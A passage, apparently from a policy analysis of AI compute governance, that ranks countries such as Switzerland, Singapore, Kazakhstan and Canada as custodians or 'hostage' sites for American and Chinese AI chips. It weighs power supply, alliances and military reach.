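Switzerland is the best candidate to hold the chips, whether they are running or stored. If the chips are switched off, Singapore gains the most, because its main weakness is power, and it draws level with New Zealand, Norway and Canada. The UAE falls well behind, because its main strength is electricity.

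The ranking nearly reverses for hostage siting. Kazakhstan and Mongolia rank last for custody because they couldn't resist China, but that weakness is an advantage in a hostage scheme for American chips. Kazakhstan is the better place to run the chips because it has about thirteen times as much electricity as Mongolia. Mongolia is the better place to store them because it has no alliance that might bring in Russian troops. However, Russia borders both countries and could reach the chips before China did.

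Canada is still the obvious host for Chinese chips, as in Plan A. Iceland could store them or run a small number, and American forces would reach it long before Chinese forces.

A change in one rating could change the custody ranking. If the tariff dispute convinced China that Switzerland would always give in to Washington, it might refuse Switzerland as it would refuse Norway. It might also reject New Zealand because it belongs to the Five Eyes. That would leave only Singapore, which is much better suited to storing a large pool of chips than to running one.
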